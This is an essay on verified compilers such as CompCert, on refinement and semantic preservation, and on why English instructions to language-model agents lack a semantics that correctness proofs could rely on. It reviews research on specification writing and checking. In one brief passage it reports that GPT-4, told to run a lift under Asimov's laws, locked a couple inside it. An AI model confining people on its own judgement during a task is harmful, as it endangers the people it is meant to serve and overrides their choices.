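# What verified compilation and semantic preservation can teach about specifying language-model components

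## What does a verified compiler prove?

A compiler translates source code, written in a human-readable language such as C, into compiled code, the low-level instructions that a processor executes. A verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that the compiled code behaves as the source program allows. The idea dates from 1967, when John McCarthy and James Painter published a correctness proof for a compiler that handled only arithmetic expressions. Five years later, Robin Milner and Richard Weyhrauch used a computer to check such a proof. Verifying compilers for realistic languages took decades more. The best-known verified compiler today is CompCert, which accepts almost all of C. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) sets out the central part of its proof.

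Ordinary compilers contain bugs that can silently turn a correct program into a faulty one. The CompCert manual collects evidence of how common this is. In 1995, testers found defects in integer division in twelve of twenty commercial compilers. A later team tested compilers on random C programs for two and a half years and reported more than 325 new bugs; every compiler they tried produced wrong code for some valid input. This hardly matters for everyday software, because programmers' own mistakes far outnumber the compiler's. It matters much more when someone has proved a source program safe, because the proof applies to the source code, but the processor runs the compiled code.

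Software built on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has a similar gap. Companies give a model instructions in plain English and let it carry them out, but nobody has proved that its actions stay within what the instructions allow. How much of the compiler writers' achievement could carry over depends on what their theorem establishes, which is more exact and more limited than "proved correct" suggests.

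### Semantics and observable behaviour

A compiler like the 1967 one turns the expression 1 + 2 into three instructions for a simple machine that keeps its numbers in a stack: push 1, push 2, add the top two. These instructions look nothing like the expression, so anyone who claims that they translate it correctly has to say what the expression and the instructions each mean.

That meaning comes from a semantics, a precise rule that assigns to every program the behaviours it may show. CompCert needs one semantics for C and another for the assembly language (the human-readable form of processor instructions) of each processor family it supports. The official definition of C is a standard written in English, so CompCert's developers had to write a mathematical version. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, treat any difference between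 that version and what programmers take C to mean as a possible source of error in its own right.

An observable behaviour is what an outsider can see of a program's run. Leroy defines it as a trace of input and output events, together with how the run ends, if it does. Each event records which outside function the program called, with what values, and what came back. A program can terminate with an exit code, run forever, or "go wrong" by reaching an operation that the semantics does not define, such as a division by zero. A program that runs forever may keep producing output, as a web server does, or run silently, like an empty loop.

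The trace omits whatever happens inside the machine between two events. Knothe and Bringmann (2026) explain that a trace of every operation would prevent the compiler from reordering operations or changing the control flow, which is what most optimisation consists of. The trace also omits running time and memory use.

Leroy writes S for the source program, C for the compiled code and B for a behaviour. S ⇓ B means that S may run with behaviour B. The definition uses "may" because a program can behave differently on different inputs, and the language sometimes allows more than one behaviour for the same input.

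### Why refinement and not equality

The most obvious demand on a compiler is that source and compiled code have exactly the same set of behaviours:

∀B: S ⇓ B ⇔ C ⇓ B

One definition of semantic preservation requires that, for every behaviour B, the source program S may show B if and only if the compiled code C may. Leroy rejects this as too strict, and an example from the C language shows why. In the expression `f() + g()`, the language doesn't specify which function runs first. If `f` prints "a" and `g` prints "b", the source program may print "ab" or "ba". A compiler that runs `f` first produces code that always prints "ab". This is acceptable because the language allows either order, but the compiled code has only one of the source program's two behaviours, so it doesn't meet the definition.

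The remedy is to keep only half of the condition:

∀B: C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B

Every behaviour of the compiled code is one that the source allows. This relation is called refinement. Leroy also calls it backward simulation, because the argument starts from the compiled code and works back to the source. The compiled code may have fewer behaviours than the source allows. A program that halts at once without output still has a behaviour, "terminate with an empty trace", and the source must allow that too.

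Even refinement forbids too much. Suppose the source contains the line `x = 10 / n;` and never uses x afterwards. If n is zero, the source goes wrong at this line. An optimising compiler notices that nobody needs the result and deletes the division, after which the compiled code sails past the point where the source failed. That is a behaviour the source did not have, although few people would call the deletion a mistake. Leroy therefore limits the demand to source programs that cannot go wrong. He writes Safe(S) when none of the behaviours of S is a "going wrong" behaviour:

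If Safe(S), then ∀B: C ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B

Showing that S is safe is a separate job, which falls to the programmer or to an analysis tool.

C does not fix an outcome for either evaluation order or division by zero, but it treats the two differently. Evaluation order is *unspecified*, which Monniaux and Boulmé explain means that the compiler may choose within a certain range of possibilities, so a program that relies on it gets one of several acceptable results. Division by zero is *undefined*, which they explain means that anything can happen. The compiler guarantees nothing, and the program may halt or carry on with arbitrary results. Reading past the end of an array is also undefined, and attackers exploit such errors.

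CompCert's current theorem goes slightly beyond Leroy's restriction to safe programs. The manual states that for every source program S that compiles without an error, the behaviour of the compiled code "improves on one of the allowed observable behaviors of S". CompCert's *Module Complements*, a file of machine-checked corollaries, explains what "improves on" means. The compiled code's behaviour is either identical to one of the source's, or it replaces a "going wrong" behaviour with a more defined one. Even then, as Knothe and Bringmann state, the compiler must not alter the trace up to the point where the undefined behaviour occurs. If a program prints "start" and then divides by zero, the compiled code must also print "start", but it may do anything afterwards.

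### Preserving a specification

People who verify software usually care less about matching the source than about a specification, a statement of which behaviours are acceptable. Leroy models it as a condition Spec(B) that each behaviour either meets or fails. A program satisfies the specification if all its behaviours meet the condition, which he writes S ⊨ Spec. The compiler preserves the specification if

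S ⊨ Spec ⇒ C ⊨ Spec

Preserving a single specification is a weaker requirement than refinement. In Leroy's example, the specification is "print a prime number", the source program prints 7, and the compiled code prints 11. Both numbers are prime, so the compiler has preserved the specification, but refinement fails because the source never allowed 11.

The weaker property gives compiler writers more freedom, but its proof holds for only one specification. If the customer changes the requirement to "print a prime number below ten", the 11 becomes wrong and someone has to redo the proof. A refinement proof doesn't depend on a particular specification, so it covers every reasonable one, meaning one that rules out going wrong. Suppose S satisfies such a specification, Spec. Then S is safe, so refinement applies, and every behaviour of C is also a behaviour of S. Since all behaviours of S meet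 Spec, all behaviours of C do too.

The converse also holds. If Spec is the set of behaviours that a safe program allows, then a compiler that preserves Spec has refined the program. So for safe programs, refinement is equivalent to preserving every specification, and we don't need to know in advance which one the user will care about.

The proviso about going wrong is necessary, as CompCert shows with the specification "the program goes wrong on an undefined behavior". A faulty source program satisfies this specification, but the compiled code may not, because the compiler may have deleted the faulty operation. The corollary therefore covers only specifications that exclude going wrong, which are the only ones that people who build reactors or aircraft need.

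This corollary is why such users want a verified compiler. They run analysis tools on the C source to establish that the program never reads outside an array or never opens a valve too early, and the compiler's theorem implies that the same is true of the compiled code.

### How CompCert's proof works

CompCert compiles C to assembly in fifteen passes, through eight intermediate languages, each a little closer to the machine than the last. Every intermediate language has its own semantics, and every pass has its own proof. The fifteen proofs combine into one for the whole compiler because semantic preservation (the property that compiled code refines its source program, or stands in a similar exactly stated relation to it) is transitive for all the relations above. If the second program preserves the first and the third preserves the second, then the third preserves the first. Leroy found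 that small passes make the proofs easier, because the difficulty of a proof grows faster than the size of the pass. An early version of CompCert assigned registers and moved the overflow to memory in a single pass, and splitting it in two made the proofs simpler overall.

Within a pass, the users want refinement, which reasons from the compiled code back to the source. That direction is awkward to prove. One step of the source often becomes several instructions, and halfway through them the machine is in a state that corresponds to nothing in the source. Leroy proves the opposite direction, a forward simulation:

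∀B ∉ Wrong: S ⇓ B ⇒ C ⇓ B

Here Wrong is the set of "going wrong" behaviours. Every other behaviour of the source is also a behaviour of the compiled code.

The proof starts from a relation between source states and compiled-code states, for instance "variable x in the source has the same value as register 3 in the compiled code". It must then show that the relation holds at the start and that, whenever the source takes a step, the compiled code can take some steps that emit the same events and lead to a state that again matches. It must also show that if the source has finished, the compiled code has finished too, with the same exit code. Because the relation holds again after each matched step, the proof covers runs of any length.

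"Some steps" must include zero steps, because an optimiser deletes useless operations and may leave nothing in the compiled code to match a source step. But then the source could loop forever without observable effects while the compiled code took no steps, and each individual step would pass the test even though only the source runs forever. Leroy rules this out by attaching a measure to each source state. The measure must decrease whenever the compiled code takes no step, and it ranges over values that cannot decrease forever, so the compiled code must eventually take a step.

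Forward simulation alone is not enough for users. Suppose a source program always prints 7, and the compiled code sometimes prints 7 and sometimes erases the disk. Forward simulation holds, because every behaviour of the source is also a behaviour of the compiled code. Requiring the compiled code to be deterministic rules out the second outcome. A safe source program has at least one behaviour B, and by forward simulation the compiled code has B too. If the compiled code is deterministic, B is its only behaviour, and since the source allows B, the compiled code refines the source.

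Strictly speaking, assembly code is not deterministic, since a program that reads from a keyboard can behave differently each time it runs. Leroy separates this variation from any that comes from the program itself by modelling the outside world as a function, W. Given the name of an outside call and its arguments, W returns an answer and an updated world for the next call. He shows that once W is fixed, a program in CompCert's assembly language has only one behaviour, so all the variation comes from the environment.

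Knothe and Bringmann state the same requirement as two properties. The target must be *determinate*, meaning that different runs can diverge only after an outside call. The source must be *receptive*, meaning that if it can proceed on one answer from outside, it can proceed on any other. Given both properties, they derive backward preservation from forward preservation.

The evaluation order of `f() + g()` needs separate treatment. A forward simulation from full C would be false, because the source may print "ba" and the compiled code never does. CompCert's corollaries therefore include only the backward result for C with all its permitted evaluation orders. The results in both directions start from a second semantics of C that already fixes the order the compiler uses.

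The proof therefore depends on determinism, and the method fails without it. Leroy discusses programs whose threads (parts that run at the same time) share memory without coordination. The compiler splits one step in the source into several instructions, and another thread can run between them, so the compiled program has behaviours that its source never had. He expected that a preservation theorem would be possible only for programs with disciplined access to shared memory.

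Verification took considerable effort even without threads. The part of the compiler that Leroy describes, which translates a simplified C-like language called Cminor into assembly for the PowerPC processor, took about 37,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) and roughly two person-years. The compiler itself accounts for 14 per cent of those lines.

### What the theorem leaves open

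Leroy's definition of a verified compiler contains an exit. He models the compiler as a function Comp that, given a source program, returns either compiled code, written OK(C), or an error. The compiler counts as verified if a formal proof accompanies it for

∀S, C: Comp(S) = OK(C) ⇒ S ≈ C

where ≈ stands for whichever preservation property one has chosen. The condition applies only when the compiler produces code. A compiler that answers every program with an error message meets the definition perfectly, and Leroy remarks that it is verified "although useless". CompCert itself gives up on some legal programs, for example when a single function needs more than 2³¹ bytes for its bookkeeping area on the stack, the region of memory that holds data for functions in progress. Whether a compiler copes with the programs that people actually write is a matter for testing. The guarantee is that it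 never produces wrong code in silence, and a refusal is the price it may charge for that.

The theorem doesn't cover speed either. Measured on common benchmarks, CompCert's code runs about 10 per cent slower than that of GCC, the standard free compiler, at GCC's first level of optimisation, and about twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code. The omission of memory is more serious. Leroy's semantics assume that memory never runs out, but compilation can increase the stack a program needs, so a source program that fits into a given stack can become machine code that overflows it and crashes. Leroy concedes that this significantly weakens the theorem. He suggests establishing the memory bound directly on the compiled code, which is feasible for the restricted style of programming common in critical systems.

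The proof also does not cover what the programmer intended. If a payroll program pays everybody twice, the machine-checked proof guarantees that the compiled code does too. The intent gap is the difference between what a person means and what they write in a program or specification, and a verified compiler does not change it.

Programs with undefined behaviour get almost nothing. The events before the error are safe under CompCert's current theorem, and everything after it is open. This is harsher than it may seem, because undefined behaviour in C is easy to commit and hard to spot, so the theorem is worth most to people who have already excluded it by other means. (The proof also relies on the two semantics being right, on the proof assistant, and on the tenth or so of the compiler's algorithms that remain unproved.)

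### A current use in nuclear power plants

*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a user whose needs fit well within these limits. Framatome, a builder of nuclear plant equipment, sells a family of digital control systems whose tasks include shutting a reactor down safely. Control engineers program these systems by drawing diagrams rather than writing C. They choose function blocks from a menu of more than 100 types and connect them with lines that represent signals. A generator turns the diagram into C code. A separate program, which shares no source code with the generator, checks the C code against the diagram before CompCert compiles it for an ARM processor.

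The checker's rule for block order is a practical example of refinement. If the output of an addition feeds a multiplication, the addition has to run first within each cycle. If two blocks are not connected, the diagram doesn't specify their order, and the generator may choose either. The checker therefore tests only for the required orderings instead of comparing the code with one fixed sequence of blocks.

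Semantic preservation matters to the safety case because the engineers run simulations and model checking (an automatic search through a system's possible states) on the diagrams. They could conclude little about the reactor from those results if a translation further down the chain could change the diagrams' meaning. But Berard and Kreckel judge that the verified chain does not and will not replace comprehensive validation of the complete system. They expect it to help more with small, local changes to a diagram at a later stage.

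Their paper also shows that proving a compiler correct doesn't make its output fast. The generated C code moves thousands of small signal records, and CompCert translated each move into a block copy that its optimisations couldn't improve, so the compiled code was correct but slow. The two engineers extended a research version of CompCert to merge neighbouring copies and use wider instructions, with proofs for the new steps. On 82 control processors, the routines that distribute input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average, and 1.90 times as fast once the generator also sorted its variables in a convenient order. A proved pass now also does most of the block-copy expansion, which was previously left to unproved code. Framatome has not yet brought the improvement into the product.

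### Translating an instruction and acting on it

A shop might use a language model as a support agent. The model reads customers' emails and can look up orders, issue refunds and ask a manager. Its instruction is "Refund customers whose order arrived damaged, but ask a manager about large amounts."

Traces apply easily to this agent. Each lookup, refund and question to the manager is a call to an outside function, with arguments and a result, so a day's work is a list of events much like those in CompCert's semantics. The list omits the arithmetic inside the model, just as CompCert's traces omit the processor's registers. But the comparison with a compiler depends on how the shop uses the model.

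The shop might use the model as a *translator*. The model receives the instruction once and writes a program, which runs later on every case. One line of that program might refund a damaged order if it cost less than 100 euros and otherwise send a question to the manager. The model now takes the compiler's place, with the instruction as S and the program as C. Because C is fixed before the first customer writes in, someone can read it, object to the 100-euro limit, test it, or throw it away. If the program is written in the programming language C, a compiler like CompCert can compile it, and CompCert's theorem covers most of the remaining steps to the code the processor runs.

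The agent as described is an *interpreter*. It reads the instruction together with each email and acts immediately. It writes no program, so there is no line of code that contains the number 100. It decides again with each email what counts as a large amount, perhaps 80 euros on Monday and 120 on Tuesday, and the refund itself may be the first visible sign of that decision. A model that writes a short script and runs it immediately falls between a compiler and an interpreter. The script can be checked before it takes effect, but only if somebody has built in that check.

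Interpreters are nothing exotic in ordinary computing. CompCert includes one, which executes a C program directly and stops with a complaint when it meets undefined behaviour. Their correctness can take the same form as a compiler's. Write I(S) for the interpreter at work on the program S, and refinement becomes

∀B: I(S) ⇓ B ⇒ S ⇓ B

The formula is nearly the same for an interpreter, but an interpreter lacks two practical advantages of a compiler. When a compiler reports an error, nothing has happened yet in the outside world. An interpreter fails mid-run, when the events already in its trace, including any refunds, have taken place. An interpreter also produces no output text to examine, so the proof has to cover the interpreter itself. A C interpreter is a program whose rules were all written by people, while the support agent's interpreter is a very large collection of numbers produced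 by training.

Either way, the right-hand side of the formula is S ⇓ B, which requires a semantics for S. The semantics for Cminor, PowerPC assembly and their underlying memory model took about 2,500 lines of Coq. No one has written a corresponding semantics for the instruction "Refund customers whose order arrived damaged".

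## Can instructions in ordinary language play the part of a source program?

Refinement compares the set of behaviours an implementation can produce with the set its specification allows. The support agent's behaviours are observable, but the instruction "Refund customers whose order arrived damaged, but ask a manager about large amounts" doesn't define the set of behaviours it allows. Until somebody defines that set, the claim that the agent refines its instruction is neither true nor false.

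Compiler writers start with a defined meaning for the source language. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* assumes a semantics for both the source and target languages before stating its preservation properties. Somebody had to write the semantics for C, whose official definition is in English, but C has a limited number of constructs, so once the semantics fixes what each one means, including `if` and `+`, it covers every C program. English has no such list of constructs, and what "damaged" and "large" mean depends on the shop, the goods and sometimes the customer, so a semantics for one instruction would be little help with the next.

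### The case for calling a model a compiler

Programmers have compared language models to compilers since at least 2023. The blog post *LLMs are compilers* (LLMs are large language models) presents prompting as the next step in the move to higher-level languages. People once wrote assembly by hand, but good compilers made that skill irrelevant, and nobody now argues for going back. On this view, English is the next source language, and C++ or Java becomes output that nobody reads. Programmers' habits already fit this view, since they tend to adjust the prompt or start again when generated code is wrong, instead of debugging it. The post acknowledges that models make mistakes but expects them to become as reliable as compilers. The tutorial *LLMs Are Stochastic Compilers* (2023) also treats prompts as programs in a high-level language, though its subtitle calls the analogy imprecise.

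Recent evidence supports the forecast about reliability. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave AI agents 161 small programming problems described in English. For each problem, the agents had to write a formal specification, a program, and a machine-checked proof that the program meets the specification. The best agent succeeded on 151, counting only specifications that were defensible readings of the description. The agent judged which readings were defensible, and the researchers inspected its judgements.

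Defenders can also point out that compilers have always made some decisions for programmers. A C compiler chooses which register holds a variable and whether `f` or `g` runs first in `f() + g()`. Refinement exists partly to permit such choices. Perhaps a model may likewise choose the limit for "large amounts".

The best argument against treating instructions as a source program holds even if the model makes no mistakes. Suppose a model never misreads a sentence or invents a fact, and always writes a program that a sensible person would accept as one way to carry out the instruction. Asked for a refund program, it might set the limit at 50 euros or at 500. It might compare that limit with the price of the broken item or of the whole order, and it might take the customer's word for the damage or require a photograph. The instruction leaves these choices open, so the model has to make them,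 and the shop's owner finds out what it chose by reading the program or seeing which refunds it issues. A better model can't recover the owner's preferences from the instruction, because the owner didn't include them.

The choices C leaves open are different because the language definition limits them. The standard function `malloc` returns either a block of memory of at least the requested size or a null pointer. Which block it returns is open, but the programmer knows the possible outcomes and can write code that works for all of them. By contrast, nobody has listed the possible meanings of "large", and the owner cares which one the agent adopts. An instruction is underspecified when it leaves open a choice that its author cares about.

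A model can fill some of this gap by guessing. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. It tested models with prompts that stated only some of the requirements and measured how often the models met the others. In 41.1 per cent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. This figure was highest for format requirements, at 70.7 per cent, and much lower, at 22.9 per cent, for requirements that apply only under some condition, which make up most of a refund policy.

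Writing down every requirement did not fully solve the problem either. As Yang and colleagues put more requirements into one prompt, performance dropped by up to 19 per cent. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well handle longer lists, but somebody still has to think of the requirements.

### Three candidates for the missing semantics

The most natural candidate is the author's intent. Let S ⇓ B hold whenever the shop's owner would accept behaviour B. Refinement then means that the agent never does anything the owner would object to. But a proof of refinement has to cover every possible behaviour on every possible email, and only the owner can judge whether a behaviour is acceptable. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) makes this point about specifications in general, saying that the user is the only oracle, or authority that can settle whether a specification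 is right.

The owner may not have an answer either. If a customer writes that her mug arrived chipped, but that she likes it and would accept half the price back, the owner has probably never considered partial refunds. The owner will decide when asked, and might decide differently next month. So the set of acceptable behaviours depends partly on views the owner hasn't written down and partly on views the owner hasn't formed yet.

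A semantics could instead admit every reasonable reading of the instruction. Suppose that "large" can reasonably mean anything above a limit L, where L is between 50 and 500 euros. A reading with limit L requires the agent to refund amounts up to L directly and to ask the manager about anything above it. Let S ⇓ B hold if at least one of these readings allows B. For a damaged order worth 200 euros, the semantics allows both a direct refund and a question, so the agent refines the instruction whichever it does. If the owner had a limit of 100 euros in mind, the agent may still refund the 200 euros without asking, and the theorem remains true. The agent may also refund 200 euros to one customer without asking and then ask the manager about a 60-euro refund for another, unless the semantics adds that L must stay the same throughout a run.

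A stricter definition, in which S ⇓ B holds only when *all* reasonable readings allow B, makes things worse. When the amount is 200 euros, the reading with a limit of 100 forbids a direct refund, and the reading with a limit of 300 forbids anything else. No behaviour satisfies both readings, so no agent could refine the instruction.

Both versions also assume that someone can say which readings are reasonable. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, approach this as courts approach statutes. A panel of interpreters judged whether behaviour complied with a rule in 5,000 scenarios drawn from a collection of chatbot conversations. The panel agreed more often after the researchers revised ambiguous rules or prescribed an interpretive strategy like those that guide judges, so these methods narrow the range of readings but don't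 reduce it to one.

They also give an example of how much the interpretation of a fixed rule can change. They told GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm, and described a lockdown during an epidemic. GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift to protect them. Later in the same conversation it let them out, on the ground that further confinement risked more harm than good.

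Long, professionally drafted instructions can still be contradictory or ambiguous. AI companies publish long documents, called model specs, that describe how their models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports on more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model must rank one value above another. Twelve leading models disagreed in their answers, partly because the specs contradict themselves or allow several interpretations. Where the models disagreed most, they violated the spec 5 to 13 times as often.

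The remaining candidate gives up on the sentence and looks at the model. Let S ⇓ B hold whenever the model, given the instruction S, may produce B. Writing M(S) for the model at work on S, refinement becomes

∀B: M(S) ⇓ B ⇒ M(S) ⇓ B

This is true of every model, including one that refunds everybody who writes in. Preservation holds by definition and tells the owner nothing.

Someone might object that a few programming languages have had no definition beyond their main implementation. In those cases the definition does some work, because a second implementation can be wrong by differing from the first. A shop could do the same by declaring today's model the reference and demanding that next year's model behave identically. That is a real property, and it can fail. When Yang and colleagues replaced one version of GPT-4o with the next, the model became 48 per cent less likely to make its output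 easy to skim, a requirement that the prompt had left unstated. Across all the updates they studied, large drops in accuracy were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. But agreement between two models says nothing about refunds. If the old model was too generous, a faithful successor is too generous as well. (That a model may also answer the same email differently on two occasions is a separate difficulty.)

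### Writing a specification instead

The alternative is for someone to turn the English instruction into a formal specification, and for the theorem to relate the program to that specification instead of to the English. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) were early to call for this approach, in *Specifications*. They argue that engineers can build reliable systems from parts only if they know what each part should do, and that software based on language models mostly lacks such descriptions.

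They distinguish a *statement specification*, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a *solution specification*, which describes how to verify a result. For ordinary software, a requirements document is a statement specification and a set of tests is a solution specification. Sometimes one sentence is both. "Solve x³ − x = 0" states the task, and anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. The refund instruction is a vague statement specification with no solution specification, so someone who reads in the agent's log that it refunded 120 euros without asking cannot tell whether that was an error.

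Stoica and colleagues collect examples of failures, including an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about which tickets were eligible for a refund. The airline eventually had to honour what the chatbot had promised. They suggest writing down the policies so that a program can verify answers against them, and having the chatbot ask customers to clarify ambiguous questions. Verifying answers would catch those that contradict the written policy, but it wouldn't help where the policy itself is vague.

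Lahiri discusses the same cause with a smaller example. A user asks for a program that will "remove duplicates" from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or it could drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. A language model typically writes the first program, which runs and looks right but is wrong for a user who wanted the second. This mismatch is an example of the intent gap, which is as old as programming. Lahiri argues that AI widens the gap because models produce code faster than people can review it and the code looks plausible even when it is wrong.

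He proposes translating the user's intent into something a machine can check. If the user wants the 2 gone entirely, two conditions are enough: every number in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the result. A program that returns [1, 2, 3, 4] fails the first condition.

Such specifications range from tests, each of which fixes the output for one input, to complete descriptions in specialised languages, from which a verified tool generates the program. 3DGen, a system described by Lahiri, uses AI agents to translate the English documents that define internet protocols into such a language. It has produced provably correct parsers, programs that decode incoming data, for 20 standard network formats. Once the agents have written the formal text, the remaining steps are a compiler problem of the kind CompCert solves.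 No theorem yet covers the step from English to the formal text, so the intent gap now lies between the requirement and the specification.

### Soundness and completeness

A specification can miss its author's intent in two directions. Lahiri calls it *sound* if it accepts all correct behaviour, and *complete* if it rejects all incorrect behaviour. Write R for the set of input-output pairs that the user wants and F for the set that the specification accepts. Soundness is R ⊆ F and completeness is F ⊆ R. A specification with both properties accepts exactly what the user wants. (Some researchers swap the two words, and what follows keeps to Lahiri's usage.)

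If a specification is unsound, a correct program fails verification and somebody investigates, but if it is incomplete, an incorrect program passes and has a proof that it meets the specification.

R exists only in the user's head, so nobody can check either inclusion directly. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) uses tests as a stand-in. Each test pairs an input with a correct output. A specification is sound with respect to the tests if it accepts every pair. To measure completeness, Lahiri's tool alters the outputs slightly, for instance by dropping an element from a list, and calculates the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects. This requires the specification and a verifier, but no program.

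One of his cases concerns Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The task was to find the elements that two arrays, a and b, have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification with two conditions:

- for every x, if x is in the result, then x is in a and x is in b;
- no element occurs twice in the result.

Human reviewers had given the specification their top label, "strong". For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the right answer is [4, 5], and the specification accepts it. It rejects [6], because 6 is not in the second array. But it also accepts [4] and [5], and its completeness score is 0.6. It accepts the empty list too, because an empty list has no element that could violate either condition. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list would therefore pass verification.

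The condition requires every element of the result to be in both arrays, but it also needs to require every element in both arrays to be in the result. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" adds this requirement, so the empty list fails whenever the arrays share an element.

It is easy to make the same mistake when writing rules for the refund agent. An agent that never refunds anyone would satisfy the rule "Every refund goes to a customer whose order arrived damaged", even though the rule sounds good.

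Lahiri applied his measure to 64 specifications that people had already labelled for quality by hand, and it agreed with most of the labels. It also exposed at least three specifications labelled "strong" that were too weak, along with several tests that the labellers had miscopied, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25. The method's reliability depends on the quality of its tests and altered outputs. A specification can reject every altered output that a simple tool generates and still accept the mistake that a real program makes.

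### Asking the author

If only the user can judge whether a program is correct, it makes sense to consult the user efficiently. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that does this with concrete examples. A model generates several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate, picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly, and asks the user whether that test should pass. Because the split is as even as possible, either answer eliminates many candidates.

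The shop owner might be asked whether the agent should refund a broken 90-euro vase without checking first. If the owner says yes at 90 euros and no at 200, the limit is between those amounts. A few well-chosen questions can greatly narrow the range without requiring the owner to define "large".

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea on 15 programmers, most of them from universities. For each of three small Python tasks, the programmers had to find the correct program, if there was one, among five candidates that a model might have offered. Participants who simply saw all five candidates were right 40 per cent of the time. When the assistant first showed them two tests and asked whether each should pass, they were right 84 per cent of the time and reported a lower mental workload.

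In another version, participants saw only the input of each test and had to supply the output. They were right 64 per cent of the time, but with so few people the improvement on 40 per cent was not statistically significant. One task explains part of the difference. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, and the test input was [1, 2, 4, 6]. The correct answer is 0. Everyone who saw that answer accepted it, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3.

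Half of these participants gave an answer that contradicted the task even though they understood it, which matters for any semantics based on intent. After such an answer, TiCoder discards every correct program because it conflicts with what the user said. Fakhoury and colleagues call this a critical risk and recommend letting users skip a question.

The study was small, and its tasks were artificial: four of every five programs were wrong. A larger simulation used a reference solution to play the part of a user who never makes mistakes. Within five questions, the share of problems that the models solved with a single suggestion rose by an average of about 46 percentage points, though real users would presumably gain less.

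### How often specifications miss the requirement

Models can now write specifications for many small problems, but not reliably. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to specify 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. It tested the specifications on the site's official test cases and on its "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8 per cent of the problems. Two other leading models did so for 51.1 and 57.8 per cent, and three open-weight models for between 21.5 and 25.5 per cent. The faulty specifications omitted assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones.

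A model may be able to solve a problem without being able to specify it correctly. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems that it had specified wrongly. When they asked the model to judge its own faulty specifications, it approved 49 of 191.

People make these errors too. The 161 problems that Sosso and colleagues used come from CLEVER, a benchmark for Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Each problem has a human-written reference specification. The audit found errors in 80 of these specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding.

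Of the 80 faulty references, 48 contained mistakes in using Lean. The most common was to write "P and Q" where the author meant "if P, then Q". In the refund example, this would turn "if the order arrived damaged, the agent refunds it" into "the order arrived damaged and the agent refunds it". No agent could meet the second version, because it is false for every order that arrived intact. Wrong brackets accounted for another dozen. Other errors were in the meaning, including 21 cases where the author had misinterpreted the English description.

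Machine-checked proofs often failed to reveal the errors. The best agent proved programs correct against 34 of the faulty references, usually because the error had weakened the specification and made it easier to meet.

The audit also bears on the idea of admitting every reasonable reading. For 13 further problems, the reference was sound but the English description allowed other readings, and none of the agents' specifications matched the reading the reference's author intended. The researchers then told the best agent to list every admissible reading of each problem. It produced 290 candidate specifications for 105 problems, and only 15 of the 290 were provably equivalent to the reference. The problems are short textbook exercises, which leave far less room for interpretation than a refund policy does.

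*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for testing whether a tool can detect a specification that misses its requirement. It has 3,234 pairs, each consisting of an English requirement and a formal text in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle or Rocq. All the errors are deliberate, so the benchmark measures how well a tool detects errors, not how common they are. The Dafny errors come from CloverBench, an existing set of textbook programs with faulty variants. Some change the requirement, and others change the specification, alone or together with the program. All 182 faulty Dafny examples still pass verification. For the other three languages, Amster and colleagues altered existing theorem statements, with changes that include negating a statement, changing a number, loosening or tightening an inequality, and replacing "for all" with "there exists". About a third of all the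 pairs contain a harmless rewrite, such as a double negation, so that a tool can't score well merely by noticing edits.

Their tool, also called claimcheck, uses two models. One translates the formal text into plain English without seeing the requirement. The other compares this translation with the requirement and decides whether both describe the same guarantee. The tasks are separate because a model that has just read "remove the front element" is biased toward reading the specification that way. In one example, the specification removed the last element instead, and the comparison exposed the error because the first model had translated the specification correctly.

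Each score below is the mean of the percentage of faithful pairs the tool accepted and the percentage of faulty pairs it flagged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge throughout.

| | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

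Most of the gain over the better-informed single model comes from fewer false alarms. In Lean, claimcheck flagged 88.4 per cent of the faulty pairs, while that model flagged 95.9 per cent. The benefit also shrinks with better judges. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4 and 94.8 when it saw both texts, and a variant of the two-step method did about as well as giving it the list.

Amster and colleagues cite another benchmark of verified programs to show how common such errors are. Its makers reviewed the specifications by hand and judged that roughly one in ten was too weak and that about another one in six misstated the task.

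All of these checks take a written requirement as given. If the shop's specification requires the agent to ask a manager about any refund above 500 euros, a careful judge could reasonably confirm that this matches "ask a manager about large amounts". The owner, who had 100 euros in mind, would still have to notice the number and object.

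## Do randomness and learned behaviour rule out a correctness theorem?

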